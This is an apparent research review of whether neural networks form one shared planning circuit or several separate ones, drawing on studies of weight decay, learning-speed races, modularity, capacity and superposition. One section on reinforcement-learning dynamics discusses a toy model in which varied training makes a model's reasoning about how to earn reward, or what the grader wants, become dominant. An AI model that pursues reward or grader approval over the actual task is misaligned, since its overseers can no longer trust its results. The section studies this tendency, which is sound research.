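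The choice of optimiser may also affect sharing independently of weight decay. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed simplified versions of Muon in linear networks. Gradient descent learns a simple function first and adds complexity in stages, pausing at points where the loss is nearly flat. Muon is faster because it avoids those points, but it also loses the bias toward simple functions as a result. In their experiments, networks trained with Muon had difficulty learning structure that several tasks shared.

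### What decay does in language models

If weight decay penalized language models for the total size of their weights, removing it should change training in a way that adjusting the learning rate could not reproduce. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* by training GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text for 50,000 steps with AdamW. Decay strengths of 0.1 and 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no decay, although a penalty would normally raise it.

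D'Angelo and colleagues' explanation is that smaller weights change direction faster. A step of a given size turns a small weight vector further than a large one, so the effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. They then trained a model without decay, adjusting its learning rate at each step to match the effective rate of a model with decay, and the loss followed the same course throughout training. Decay also stabilized training in bfloat16, a low-precision number format that developers use to speed up training, which the adjusted learning rate could not do. At a learning rate of 0.001, bfloat16 models without decay broke down late in training on all three random seeds, while those with decay trained stably.

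This is good evidence that weight decay mainly affects the speed and stability of learning in such runs. It is weaker evidence about extra copies, because D'Angelo and colleagues compared losses and did not examine circuits. Two models could have identical loss curves but different numbers of planners. The models were also small, as the researchers acknowledge.

Han and colleagues examined the attention heads of models with up to 4 billion parameters. The product of a head's query and key matrices determines which positions it reads from, and the product of its value and projection matrices determines what it carries from those positions. An L2 penalty on two matrices acts as a penalty on the sum of their product's stretching factors, which tends to push the weaker factors to zero. That lowers the product's rank, the number of independent directions it uses. Attention heads are therefore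 a natural place to look for the effect if weight decay favours compact circuits.

At the default weight decay of 0.1, the matrices in a 1-billion-parameter model stayed close to full rank. Raising weight decay to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but hardly changed the rank of the value-projection product. In another family of models, the value-projection rank held steady up to a weight decay of 1.0 and collapsed above that, and performance fell sharply at the same point.

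A low-rank head can still duplicate another head's work, and one shared planner might need a high rank to handle many kinds of problem, so rank doesn't measure the number of circuits. But the result shows that the default setting exerts little pressure toward compactness, even where the theory predicts it most directly. Stronger decay can be practical. For models trained on 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, Han and colleagues got the lowest loss with strengths between 0.5 and 1.0. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than the two higher strengths they tried. Longer training seems to call for weaker decay, so the models with the most time to reorganise their circuits may also have the least pressure from decay to do so.

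### Five arithmetic tasks in one network

The most direct experiment on how a weight penalty divides a network among tasks used an explicit penalty in the loss and tested arithmetic instead of planning. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units on five tasks at once. The network received two numbers, a and b, each written as seven binary digits, and had to produce a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b), each in its own block of outputs. The design did not assign any part of the hidden layers to a particular task.

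An L1 penalty is proportional to the absolute size of each weight, so it pulls every weight toward zero with the same force. An L2 penalty pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small weights in place. L1 also penalizes redundant copies more than L2 does. If we repeat the chain calculation with absolute values, k copies of an L-weight chain have k^(1−1/L) times the penalty of one copy. For two copies of a four-weight chain, that factor is 1.68, compared with 1.41 under L2.

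To find which weights mattered to each task, Shi and colleagues set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much each of the five outputs changed. For each task, they marked the most important quarter of the weights in each matrix, leaving out any with a negligible effect. They then set all the unmarked weights to zero and checked whether the remaining circuit could still do its task. These circuits mostly kept their accuracy on their own task and did worse on the other four.

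The researchers also scored how specialised each layer was. A layer scores 0 if every important weight matters equally to all five tasks, and 1 if every important weight matters to only one. A weight that matters equally to two tasks and not at all to the others would score 0.375. Weights with larger effects count more towards the layer's score.

An L1 penalty, which pushes a network to use fewer connections, made late computation more task-specific and left early computation shared. Without a penalty, the median specialisation scores at the end of training were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 for the weights into the first, second and third hidden layers. With a penalty strength of 5 on the study's scale, the third layer's score rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.883 after 5,000. The second layer reached intermediate scores, and the first stayed comparatively unspecialised.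 Doubling the penalty did not raise the third layer's final score further (0.874).

With an L2 penalty that had the same coefficient as the L1 penalty, the circuits were larger and kept less of their accuracy, and the deeper layers were less specialised. Part of that difference may come from using the same coefficient, because a weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to an L1 penalty but only 0.01 to an L2 penalty. The L2 networks were therefore under much less pressure to remove small weights, and a stronger L2 penalty might have narrowed the difference. The L2 results also don't show what AdamW would do, because Shi and colleagues used ordinary Adam and put the penalty in the loss.

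The specialisation is consistent with the calculation that sharing takes less weight, because sharing saves weight only where tasks need the same computation. By the last hidden layer, the network is producing five different answers, and a connection that carries information about b² into the output for a+b adds weight without improving the answer. A sparsity penalty removes it. Shi and colleagues similarly suggest that early layers can keep features that several tasks use, and later layers transform them until the information each task needs is easier to separate. Their supporting proof covers a simplified linear model and does not show that training a real network must end this way.

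The pattern held when they replaced arithmetic with logical rules, when they supplied the numbers as pictures of handwritten digits, and when they used a small transformer. But in every version, all the tasks read the same input and wrote to separate outputs, which favours sharing early layers and separating later ones. Mazes, deliveries and meetings would need routing at both the input and the output, so the same pressure might produce separate early layers, a shared middle and separate late layers. Or it might produce three separate planners, if the tasks started out with different methods and the penalty removed the weak connections between them. The study can't show which would happen. The researchers also note that removing one weight at a time, as they did, can miss redundant circuits.

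Shi and colleagues also tested whether the network's circuits could be reused. The fifth task, a(a+b), needs an addition followed by a multiplication, and the network had learned both as separate tasks. The researchers fed the addition circuit's answer back in as an input alongside a, and ran the multiplication circuit on the pair. At the higher penalty strengths, this combination matched or beat the full network's accuracy on the fifth task with no further training, so the two circuits could replace a dedicated one. But the researchers had to move the answer from the output to the input themselves. The network has no connection from its last layer to its first within a single forward pass, so training could not have produced this kind of reuse, however strong the penalty.

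## Does gradient descent learn shared circuits faster than separate ones?

Training could favor a shared planner even if weight decay had no effect. If a network contains the beginnings of both a shared planner and three separate ones, whichever becomes accurate first removes the errors that the others would have learned from, so the slower circuits stay small. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) finds that shared circuits usually learn fastest in a simplified kind of network. But in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020), ordinary networks learned the same operation twice on a task that seemed ideal for sharing it.

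### How the race works

Saxe and colleagues study gated deep linear networks. In a plain linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network can do only what a single matrix could. A gate is a switch that turns a group of units or connections on or off, depending on the example. A ReLU unit in effect has its own gate, which is on only for positive inputs. With suitable gates, a linear network can learn exclusive-or (answer 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), which no plain linear network can do. The gated network's error falls along almost the same curve as that of an ordinary ReLU network.

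The main test case has M groups of input units and M groups of output units. Each task takes an example from one input group and produces the answer in one output group, so there are M² possible tasks, all of which require the same underlying mapping. Each input group has its own first layer of weights, and each output group has its own last layer. These layers handle the routing. Every task can use the middle layer, so a shared routine could form there.

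A pathway is a chain of connections from one input group to one output group. The gradient on a weight is the sum of the contributions from every pathway that runs through it. Suppose there are ten input groups and ten output groups (M = 10), with one task for each pair, and all hundred tasks are trained equally often. If the tasks share the middle layer, each middle weight receives gradient from all hundred tasks, and each weight in the first or last layer receives it from ten. If every task has a dedicated pathway, each weight receives gradient from only one task, which comes up once in every hundred examples.

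To turn these counts into speeds, Saxe and colleagues break the mapping into independent patterns derived from the correlations between inputs and outputs in the data. The network learns each pattern the way a chain with one weight per layer would. This simplification is exact only if the weights start aligned with the patterns, but simulations that start from small random weights follow the predicted curves closely.

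For one pattern, let B₁ be the strength of the first and last layers and B₂ the strength of the middle layer. If P tasks share each pathway through the middle, the strengths grow as follows:

τ · dB₁/dt = (√P / M²) · B₁B₂ · [S − B₁²B₂D]

τ · dB₂/dt = (P / M²) · B₁² · [S − B₁²B₂D]

Here τ sets the time scale, and a higher learning rate makes it smaller. S measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to outputs in the data, and D measures how strongly it appears in the inputs. The bracketed term is the remaining error, which reaches zero when the combined strength B₁²B₂ equals S/D. P appears only in the factors before the bracket, so sharing changes how fast the network learns the pattern but not what it ends up computing.

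The table below shows solutions to the equations for M = 10 and S = D = 1, with every strength starting at 0.1. "Half strength" means B₁²B₂ has reached 0.5.

| Tasks sharing a pathway (P) | Factor for first and last layers | Factor for middle layer | Time to half strength, in units of τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 914 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 359 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 101 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 38 |

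The fully shared pathway reaches half strength 24 times sooner than a dedicated one. If one network contains both kinds, then by the time the shared pathway is at half strength, each layer of a dedicated pathway has grown from 0.1 to no more than 0.104, and that pathway supplies about a thousandth of the output. As the shared pathway finishes learning, the bracket falls to zero for both, so the dedicated pathway stops growing while still tiny.

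### When sharing wins

The lead of shared circuits over separate ones depends on how many combinations of input and output the network trains on. Saxe and colleagues trained each input group with only K of the M output groups, then tested the remaining combinations. A network with a shared middle should handle these because it has already learned to read the input group and write to the output group. With M = 10, sharing won reliably once training covered about 40% of the combinations. They found roughly the same threshold with real images, using rotated pictures as input groups and shuffled labels as output groups. This gave 1,600 tasks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 10,000 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

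Their pathway counting also suggests why coverage matters. A dedicated pathway is active in one of every K × M examples, so it learns faster when K is small, while the shared pathway's speed does not depend on K. With M = 10 and the same starting strengths as in the table, the shared pathway learns 24 times as fast as a dedicated one when K is 10, about 10 times when K is 4, and 2.4 times when K is 1.

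Different planning tasks will often look like the last case. A maze problem is given as a maze, and its answer is a path through it, not a timetable. For a network that plans deliveries, mazes and meetings, M is 3 and K is 1, and by the same calculation the shared planner learns only 1.5 times as fast as the separate ones. Even this speedup assumes that the three tasks become identical after routing translates them, and that their gradients on the shared weights do not conflict. A language model may be closer to the favourable case, because people describe the same kind of problem to it as a grid, a list or a story, and ask for answers in prose, code or tables.

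Sharing also requires small initial weights. Saxe and colleagues trained networks with a range of initial weight sizes. All of them learned the trained tasks perfectly, but only those with small initial weights could handle new combinations. When the initial weights are large, the random connections already provide enough features to fit the data, so training adjusts them only slightly and each input group keeps its own random internal code.

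A more serious limitation is that Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand. For each example, they switched off every input and output group except the relevant ones, so the network never had to learn which inputs to ignore or where to send its answer. It did learn first-layer weights that put every input group into the same internal code, even for input groups that had never shared an output group in training. But the middle layer was on for every task. In an ordinary network, different inputs switch on different ReLU units, so two tasks can pass through the same layer and use mostly different weights.

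Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, partly removed this limitation by finding gated networks whose behaviour matches that of ordinary ReLU networks. In one task, a network could separate two classes either with a straight boundary or with a method like exclusive-or. They built a gated network for each method and calculated how fast it would learn. The ReLU network closely followed the learning curve of whichever gated network was faster, and it switched methods at about the predicted point, even though a straight boundary would still have worked there. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary networks can settle on the fastest gating without being given it, at least when they are small and their initial weights are very small.

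The second task was closer to multitask learning. The network received an item and one of three contexts, and had to list the item's properties, some of which depended on the context. Its learning matched that of a gated network with four pathways. The context-specific pathways were each active in two contexts, but they produced outputs for all three, and other pathways learned to cancel the resulting errors. Adding contexts or hidden layers increased this reuse.

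Gradient descent therefore favoured reuse, but it did not produce a single routine with a clear function. Disabling one of those pathways would harm several contexts at once, so it would look like a shared circuit in the usual test. Each item also used the same input units in every context, so the network did not have to learn to map different inputs to the same internal representation.

### One operation, learned twice

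Csordás and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate how similar two tasks are from how much their inputs and outputs overlap. A network received four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to produce a+b and c+d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Both sums needed the same operation, and their numbers came from the same distribution, but each sum had its own input and output units.

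The researchers tested two kinds of network. An ordinary feedforward network can't use the same weights for two sums in one pass, so they gave it one pair of numbers at a time and set the other pair's inputs to zero. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, can do one sum after the other with the same weights. They gave some LSTMs both pairs together and others one pair at a time.

After training, the researchers froze the weights and looked for the circuit behind each sum by training a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero. The mask had to preserve accuracy on one sum while keeping as few weights as possible. Reversing the mask removed exactly the weights that the sum needed. If both sums used the same adder, removing the first sum's weights would also ruin accuracy on the second.

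| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a+b | Accuracy on c+d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those needed for a+b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those needed for c+d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those needed for a+b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those needed for c+d | 99% | 2% |

Accuracy on the second sum barely fell, so these networks had learned two adders. The LSTMs that saw one pair at a time gave similar results. The feedforward network still got 20% of answers right on the sum whose weights were removed, compared with 1% for guessing, which suggests that it also had part of a redundant copy.

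In the most telling result, a check on their method, Csordás and colleagues took a trained feedforward network and copied the first pair's input and output weights into the places that served the second pair. The hidden layers then received the same input whichever pair held the numbers, and the masks showed that both sums used almost exactly the same hidden weights. So with the right input and output weights, this network could use one adder for both sums without any change to its hidden layers. Training had not produced this shared solution. Once both adders worked, there was no error left to push the second pair's input weights toward those of the first.

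Another experiment did the reverse and gave two different operations the same inputs and outputs. A network received two numbers and an instruction to add or multiply them. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers kept only the addition weights in the feedforward network, it tended to add even when the instruction was to multiply. Across the two experiments, the position of the inputs and outputs predicted weight sharing better than the similarity of the operations.

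The same pattern appeared when networks learned tasks one after another. In permuted MNIST, every task is to recognise handwritten digits, but each task shuffles the pixels in a different fixed way. A new first layer could undo the shuffle and leave the rest of the network unchanged. To make this easy, Csordás and colleagues froze the weights each task used, reset the unused ones, and gave the next task a fresh first layer. Later tasks could have reused all the frozen weights in the upper layers, but they shared less than 20% of their weights as long as unfrozen weights remained.

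When the researchers instead started each new mask with a strong preference for weights already in use, the later layers did share heavily. The old weights were therefore useful for the new task, but training had to be biased toward them. This experiment is less relevant to joint training than the two sums, because the frozen weights could not adapt to a new task. It is closer to the case where a model already has a good planner and then learns another kind of planning problem.

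Csordás and colleagues also looked for reuse within a single task. In SCAN, a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into a list of moves. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on every kind of command, then trained masks on only some of them, such as a set where "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did much worse on the combinations left out, although the same rules covered them. The LSTM's mask removed almost half of the output weights for the "jump" move. The full network had evidently used separate weights for particular combinations instead of one reusable rule for "twice".

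Masks trained on easy maths problems, such as solving equations and sorting numbers, also lost accuracy on hard ones. This is weaker evidence of duplication, because a hard problem might need extra weights even if it uses the same routine. In image classifiers, too, each class depended on weights that hardly mattered to the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, a network began to label them as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

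If a network contains several redundant circuits for one task, a mask may keep only one of them, so comparing two masks could underestimate the overlap in the network. Repeated masks on image classifiers agreed on about 93% of their weights, which suggests that this problem is small there. Csordás and colleagues also chose large networks because networks that have difficulty fitting their data share more, so their results describe networks with spare capacity.

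### Why routing is hard to learn

Csordás and colleagues think these networks fail to reuse circuits because routing is hard to learn. In a computer program, a function call passes values to a function without changing them. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for this. The weights that move a number also change how the network represents it, unless they have a very particular structure.

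To share an adder, the network would have to deliver c to the hidden layers in the same form as a. Suppose the hidden layers represent the number 7 by one pattern of activation when it arrives as a and by another when it arrives as c. An adder trained on the first pattern will give wrong answers for the second. Gradient descent can correct the second sum by changing the input weights until the patterns match, or by adjusting other hidden weights to add numbers in the second form. At the start of training the adder doesn't work yet, so matching its format has no benefit. Gradient descent adjusts whichever weights reduce the error on either sum, and two partial adders form.

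A shared planner would be harder to learn than a shared adder. An adder needs only two numbers in a consistent format, while a shared planner needs whole mazes and calendars translated into the same kind of problem. Until most of that translation works, the maze planner can't help schedule meetings, but every small improvement to a separate meeting planner reduces the loss immediately.

Attention removes part of the difficulty. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a circuit in one layer can add different pairs of numbers at different positions. But Csordás and colleagues point out that attention moves whole activation vectors, or blends of them, and cannot freely rearrange the contents of a vector. If the model stores the same kind of information in different parts of the vector for a maze and a calendar, it still has to learn to translate between the two layouts.

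Large language models do sometimes learn this translation, as Llama did for months and plain numbers in the experiments by Feucht and colleagues. That example suggests that models learn the routing when training already links the two tasks. Numbers and months often appear in the same sentence in ordinary text, and the model has to write both with the same output layer. The sums in the two-sum experiment had no inputs or outputs in common.

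This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the two papers. In Saxe and colleagues' main test, each output group receives answers from several input groups, so its weights work best if all those inputs produce the same internal code. Each input group also feeds several output groups, which links the codes of all the input groups. In the two-sum network, a and b feed only the first output and c and d only the second, so nothing connects the two pairs' codes. Here M is 2 and K is 1, and the pathway count gives a shared adder only a 1.3-fold lead, even with ideal gating. A random difference between the initial weights could easily outweigh that lead.

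The optimiser may reduce the lead further. Saxe and colleagues' equations assume plain gradient descent, in which a weight with a hundred times the gradient moves a hundred times as far. Csordás and colleagues used Adam by default, which rescales each gradient. With Adam, a weight that serves a hundred tasks moves at about the same rate as one that serves a single task, provided both gradients are steady. The shared weight may still get a steadier gradient from serving many tasks, but it loses most of the direct advantage predicted by counting pathways. Language models also train with optimisers that rescale their updates, so the 24-fold lead in the table probably considerably overstates the effect for them.

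Researchers could test this explanation directly by also training the two-sum network on the crossed tasks, where it must write a+b to the second output and c+d to the first. The operation would still be addition, but training would now include all four combinations of input pair and output. If pathway counting is right, the two adders should merge much more often, at least under plain gradient descent with small initial weights. If they stayed separate, the difficulty of routing would be a greater obstacle than the race theory implies.

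Current evidence suggests that gradient descent favours a shared circuit when inputs from several tasks already reach it in compatible forms. It does much less to create that compatibility. A network therefore seems more likely to start with separate planners for planning tasks in different formats, unless the training data often mixes the formats.

### Varied training and shared behaviour

A similar argument about speed appears in recent work on reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, and the kinds of attempt that earn high reward become more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common in a model's behaviour.

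An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to make the argument about speed. The toy model suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It divides a network's attempts at a task into those that include reasoning about how to get reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Either kind can eventually earn full reward. Training makes the more successful kind more common, and each kind improves faster the more often the network uses it. An improvement in one environment partly carries over to the others.

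Suppose that reasoning about reward gives a small advantage at first, and that this skill transfers well between environments while task-specific skills transfer poorly. With one environment, the task-specific skill may improve fast enough to dominate. With a hundred, the general skill improves from training in all of them, while each specific skill still improves mostly from training in its own. In the model's simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still become dominant if training included enough different environments.

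This is the same logic as pathway counting, with environments in place of tasks and a way of reasoning in place of a circuit. But the toy model and Apollo's framework both concern shared behaviour. They track how often a model reasons in a certain way, not which weights produce the reasoning. A model could reason about what the grader wants in every environment and still use a different planner in each to act on its conclusion.

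*Physics of RL* takes as given how much training in one environment carries over to another. In a neural network, carry-over mostly requires shared weights, since a change to weights that only one environment uses can't affect another. If practice at planning in one environment made a model better at planning in a very different one, that would be some evidence for a shared routine. But the shared weights might only prompt the model to stop and plan, so researchers would still need to disable the planning circuits themselves to find out whether both environments use the same ones.

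Behaviour-level models also explain little about how a new general strategy first appears. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. In its simulations, a trait that isn't part of the reward can still spread if it often appears in good answers. But if none of the model's possible answers shows the trait, it cannot spread, however useful it would be. Varied training could likewise strengthen a planner that already works a little in several environments, but it could not select one that has not begun to form.

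## Does running out of capacity force tasks to share?

A network that starts out with several planners might still end up with one if it runs out of capacity. The argument is that if it can't hold a separate solution for every task, it has to find a common one. Suppose the ten planners from the earlier example, with 1 million parameters each, have to fit into 4 million parameters. Ten separate planners would need 10 million, but one shared planner with ten 100,000-parameter adapters needs only 2 million.

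But the network could instead learn four of the tasks and fail at the other six, or learn a cruder planner for each. So a shortage of capacity leads to sharing only if a common solution exists and gradient descent finds it before converging on something worse.

### Full networks that fail instead of sharing

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of tasks from the MNIST digits by scrambling the pixels with a different random matrix for each task and shuffling which label went with which digit. They then trained ordinary feedforward classifiers that saw one scrambled image at a time. The number of tasks a classifier could learn rose in proportion to its size, but it never generalised to new tasks, because a single image isn't enough to work out how a new task's labels have been shuffled. With no common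 solution to find, the networks couldn't learn more tasks once they ran out of capacity.

*EMAN* (2026), which proposes a method for adding new paths to a network during training, reports a similar failure on three regression tasks. The tasks shared a path that could carry three independent directions of information. The shared path explained 90% of the variation in the answers when the tasks together needed three directions, but 48% when they needed six. Adding another path raised the 48% to 87%.

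*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) proves a general limit of this kind. If T tasks all read their answers from one shared layer Z, then

I(Z; Y₁) + … + I(Z; Y_T) ≤ C + TC.

Each term on the left is the number of bits Z carries about one task's answer. C is the layer's capacity in bits, and TC, the total correlation, measures how much the answers overlap. Suppose three tasks each have a 10-bit answer and the layer can carry 15 bits. If the answers are unrelated, TC is zero and the layer can carry only 5 bits per task on average. If the answers are always identical, TC is 20 and the layer can carry all three in full.

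TC measures the overlap between the tasks' answers, not their methods. The best route through a maze gives no information about a good meeting timetable, so TC is near zero for those two tasks even if one planner could solve both. The inequality limits what a layer can carry during a forward pass, so it doesn't support the argument for a shared planner, which is about saving weights.

### Thousands of tasks, one method

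Kirsch and colleagues also trained transformers on the scrambled digits, and in this case the tasks did have a common solution. The transformer saw a series of labelled images from one task before labelling a new image, so it could infer the labelling from the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network learns the task during a forward pass, without changing its weights.

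When trained on few tasks, the transformers memorised each one. When trained on more, they used the examples to recognise which memorised task they had been given. Once training included at least 8,192 tasks, they learned a method that also worked on new tasks. After 99 examples, a transformer labelled the next image correctly 74% of the time on new digit tasks and 62% of the time on pictures of clothing, although it had trained only on digits. The study's "general routine" is therefore a procedure for learning small classification problems.

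Only the larger transformers switched to the general method. If a shortage of weights had caused the switch, the smallest should have switched first. Kirsch and colleagues found that, across several architectures, state size (how much information about the sequence a network can hold while it runs) predicted success better than parameter count. A shared planner may also need a large state, so a network could be too small for its tasks to share one. The shared planner has to hold the rules of the current problem in its activations, while a planner that only solves mazes can have their rules built into its weights.

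Training on more tasks also delayed the switch by lengthening the plateau in the loss that came before it. In one run, the loss barely moved for around 35,000 steps before dropping sharply. Kirsch and colleagues eliminated the plateau by using the same label shuffle for a fraction of each batch. The network memorised that shuffle first, then learned the general method. So an early narrow solution doesn't always block a general one, at least when many other tasks still produce errors.

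Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem for which they could calculate both the best memorising solution and the best general one. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 examples of an input x and a target w·x plus noise, and has to predict the next target. If training uses M different tasks, the predictor with the lowest training loss stores all M lists and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The general solution is ridge regression, which ignores the stored lists and calculates w from the examples:

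ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

X holds the inputs, y holds the targets, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise.

Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the stored list, while those trained on many came to match ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues placed the threshold at the number of tasks where extra training data began moving a model closer to ridge regression instead of further away. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for a model with eight layers of width 128, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for one with four layers of width 64.

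The larger model therefore needed about eight times as many tasks, which is close to what a capacity limit would predict. At the usual 12 × width² weights per layer, the larger model has about 1.6 million weights and the smaller one about 200,000. For both models, at the lower end of the range, the stored list would contain 8% as many numbers as the model has weights.

Other results from the same study fit a capacity limit less well. Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, but making the large model wider had no effect. Raventós and colleagues also considered whether the models were just storing the tasks too imprecisely to tell them apart. The large model did better than a blurred version of the stored list, even when they chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, as the compression argument implies it should,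 but it also made the predictions worse.

### Was it capacity or speed?

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, tested the capacity explanation directly. Their network saw 100 items with labels, followed by one of those items again without its label. To predict the missing label, it could either memorise the label of every item in the training set or find the matching item earlier in the sequence and copy its label. It switched to copying when the training set contained about 10,000 items. When the researchers trained the memorising part of the network separately, it could memorise 50,000, so the network had switched well before it ran out of capacity.

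Nguyen and Reddy explain the switch as a race between memorising and learning to copy, like the race Saxe and colleagues described between shared and separate circuits. The time needed to memorise K items grew roughly as K^0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long, while the time needed to learn to copy did not depend on K. This theory predicts that the threshold should grow as sequence length to the power 1.43, and the measured power was 1.41. This strongly supports the race explanation in this network, though Nguyen and Reddy allow that capacity might matter elsewhere.

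Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found both effects in one network. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K random processes, each with its own probabilities of jumping between ten states. The network could identify the process and recall its probabilities, or it could look at what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, a method that works for any process.

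The network only memorised when it was trained on fewer than about 94 processes. Slowing down the general circuit's learning roughly doubled this threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each process raised it about tenfold. Neither change altered the network's size, so the threshold was set by the speed of learning rather than by capacity.

With more than 94 processes, the network learned the general method first but later switched to memorising the processes, because memorising gave a lower training loss. The switch took longer when there were more processes. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 processes it would never happen, because the network could no longer store and retrieve them well enough. They extrapolated that figure from how quickly the delay grew, though a separate estimate based on the share of processes memorised gave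 a similar figure of about 5,000.

| Study | General method | Number of tasks at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and colleagues | Learn to classify from labelled examples | At least 8,192 |
| Raventós and colleagues, small model | Ridge regression | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Raventós and colleagues, large model | Ridge regression | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Copy the label of a matching item | About 10,000 items |
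| Gibson and colleagues | Look at what followed the same state earlier | About 94 to appear, about 7,000 to last |

Larger models should need more tasks before a general method becomes permanent, because they can memorise more. In a simplified version of Gibson and colleagues' network, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a process's identity into predictions cut the capacity threshold tenfold. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that transformers with wider MLP blocks behave as if they penalised complexity less, and so memorise more. If the same applied to planners, larger models would be under less pressure to share one routine across tasks, unless they were also trained on a wider variety of tasks.

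However, none of these experiments compares several planners with one. The alternative to ridge regression is a single procedure that looks up entries in a long list, and Gibson and colleagues' network used one circuit to recognise every process it had memorised, so even the memorising networks didn't build a new circuit for each task. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about when a network stops storing answers and learns a method than about when it merges two working methods. The permuted-MNIST experiment by Csordás and colleagues is closer to the question of merging, because later tasks mostly used different weights from earlier ones until a layer was full.

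Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, studied how a shortage of units affects a network's internal structure. They trained small recurrent networks on up to 20 related tasks involving memory, decisions and classification. They then measured modularity, which is high when strong connections fall mostly within groups of units. In networks of 64 or 32 units, modularity had no clear relationship with the number of tasks. In networks of 25 or 16 units, which struggled to learn all the tasks, those trained on more tasks were more modular.

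Wu and Gu suggest that modules let a small network reuse its circuits. That is plausible, but a modularity score doesn't show which tasks use which module, and a network with a separate module for each task would also score highly. A later, larger study by Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), *Task-structured modularity emerges in artificial networks and aligns with brain architecture*, links modularity to task demands, network capacity and the way connections grow, according to Shi and colleagues. It also found that keeping a trained network's modular pattern of connections but resetting its weights helped the network learn afterwards, especially when capacity was tight. The layout itself was evidently useful, but this doesn't show whether tasks shared the modules.

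### How many circuits fit in one network?

A network may also have more room than its number of neurons suggests. In what researchers call superposition, it represents a feature, such as "this square is a dead end", as a pattern across many neurons, and the same neurons can be part of many patterns. A layer of D neurons has only D directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly so. This works as long as few features are active at once. Two random directions overlap by about 1/√D, so if k other features are active, they add noise of about √(k/D) to a reading of any one feature. With 10,000 neurons and 25 other active features, the noise is only about 0.05.

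The same trick can work for computation. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network of width d can imitate certain logic circuits of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. By that estimate, a network 10,000 neurons wide can imitate a circuit about a million wide. The circuits have to be sparse, and the network needs extra layers to correct errors.

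*Circuits in Superposition*, by Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, extends this from logic gates to whole networks, so it bears more directly on planners. It concludes that how many small networks fit inside a large one depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count. Suppose the large network has layers of width D and each small network has layers of width d. If every small network has its own neurons, at most D/d of them fit. But each small network needs only about d² weights per layer and the large one has D², so the number that fit by parameter count grows as (D/d)². With D = 10,000 and d = 10, the first limit is 1,000 networks and the second is on the order of a million.

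Noise keeps the real number well below that, because each active circuit slightly disturbs the others and every layer passes its errors on to the next. The original post's estimate of these errors was too low. *Circuits in Superposition 2* explains that they grow too large over several layers in the original construction, and presents a modified construction that fixes the problem. The correction matters particularly for planners, which have to carry out many steps in sequence.

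*Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected version by setting a network's weights by hand. A comment on the post reports that the framework works when

T(d/D)² < 0.004.

The left side is the number of weights in all the small networks divided by the number in the large network, so in this regime the circuits may use at most 0.4% of the available weights. The table below applies the limit to a network 10,000 neurons wide.

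| Width of each small circuit | Circuits that fit with separate neurons | Circuits that fit under the 0.004 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 40 | 250 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

By this estimate, superposition adds room only when the large network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. A simple rule for recognising dead ends might be narrow enough, but a full planner might well not be. This limit comes from one hand-built construction. A better one could exceed it, though the number of parameters must eventually set a limit. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves both lower and upper bounds on the size of such networks.

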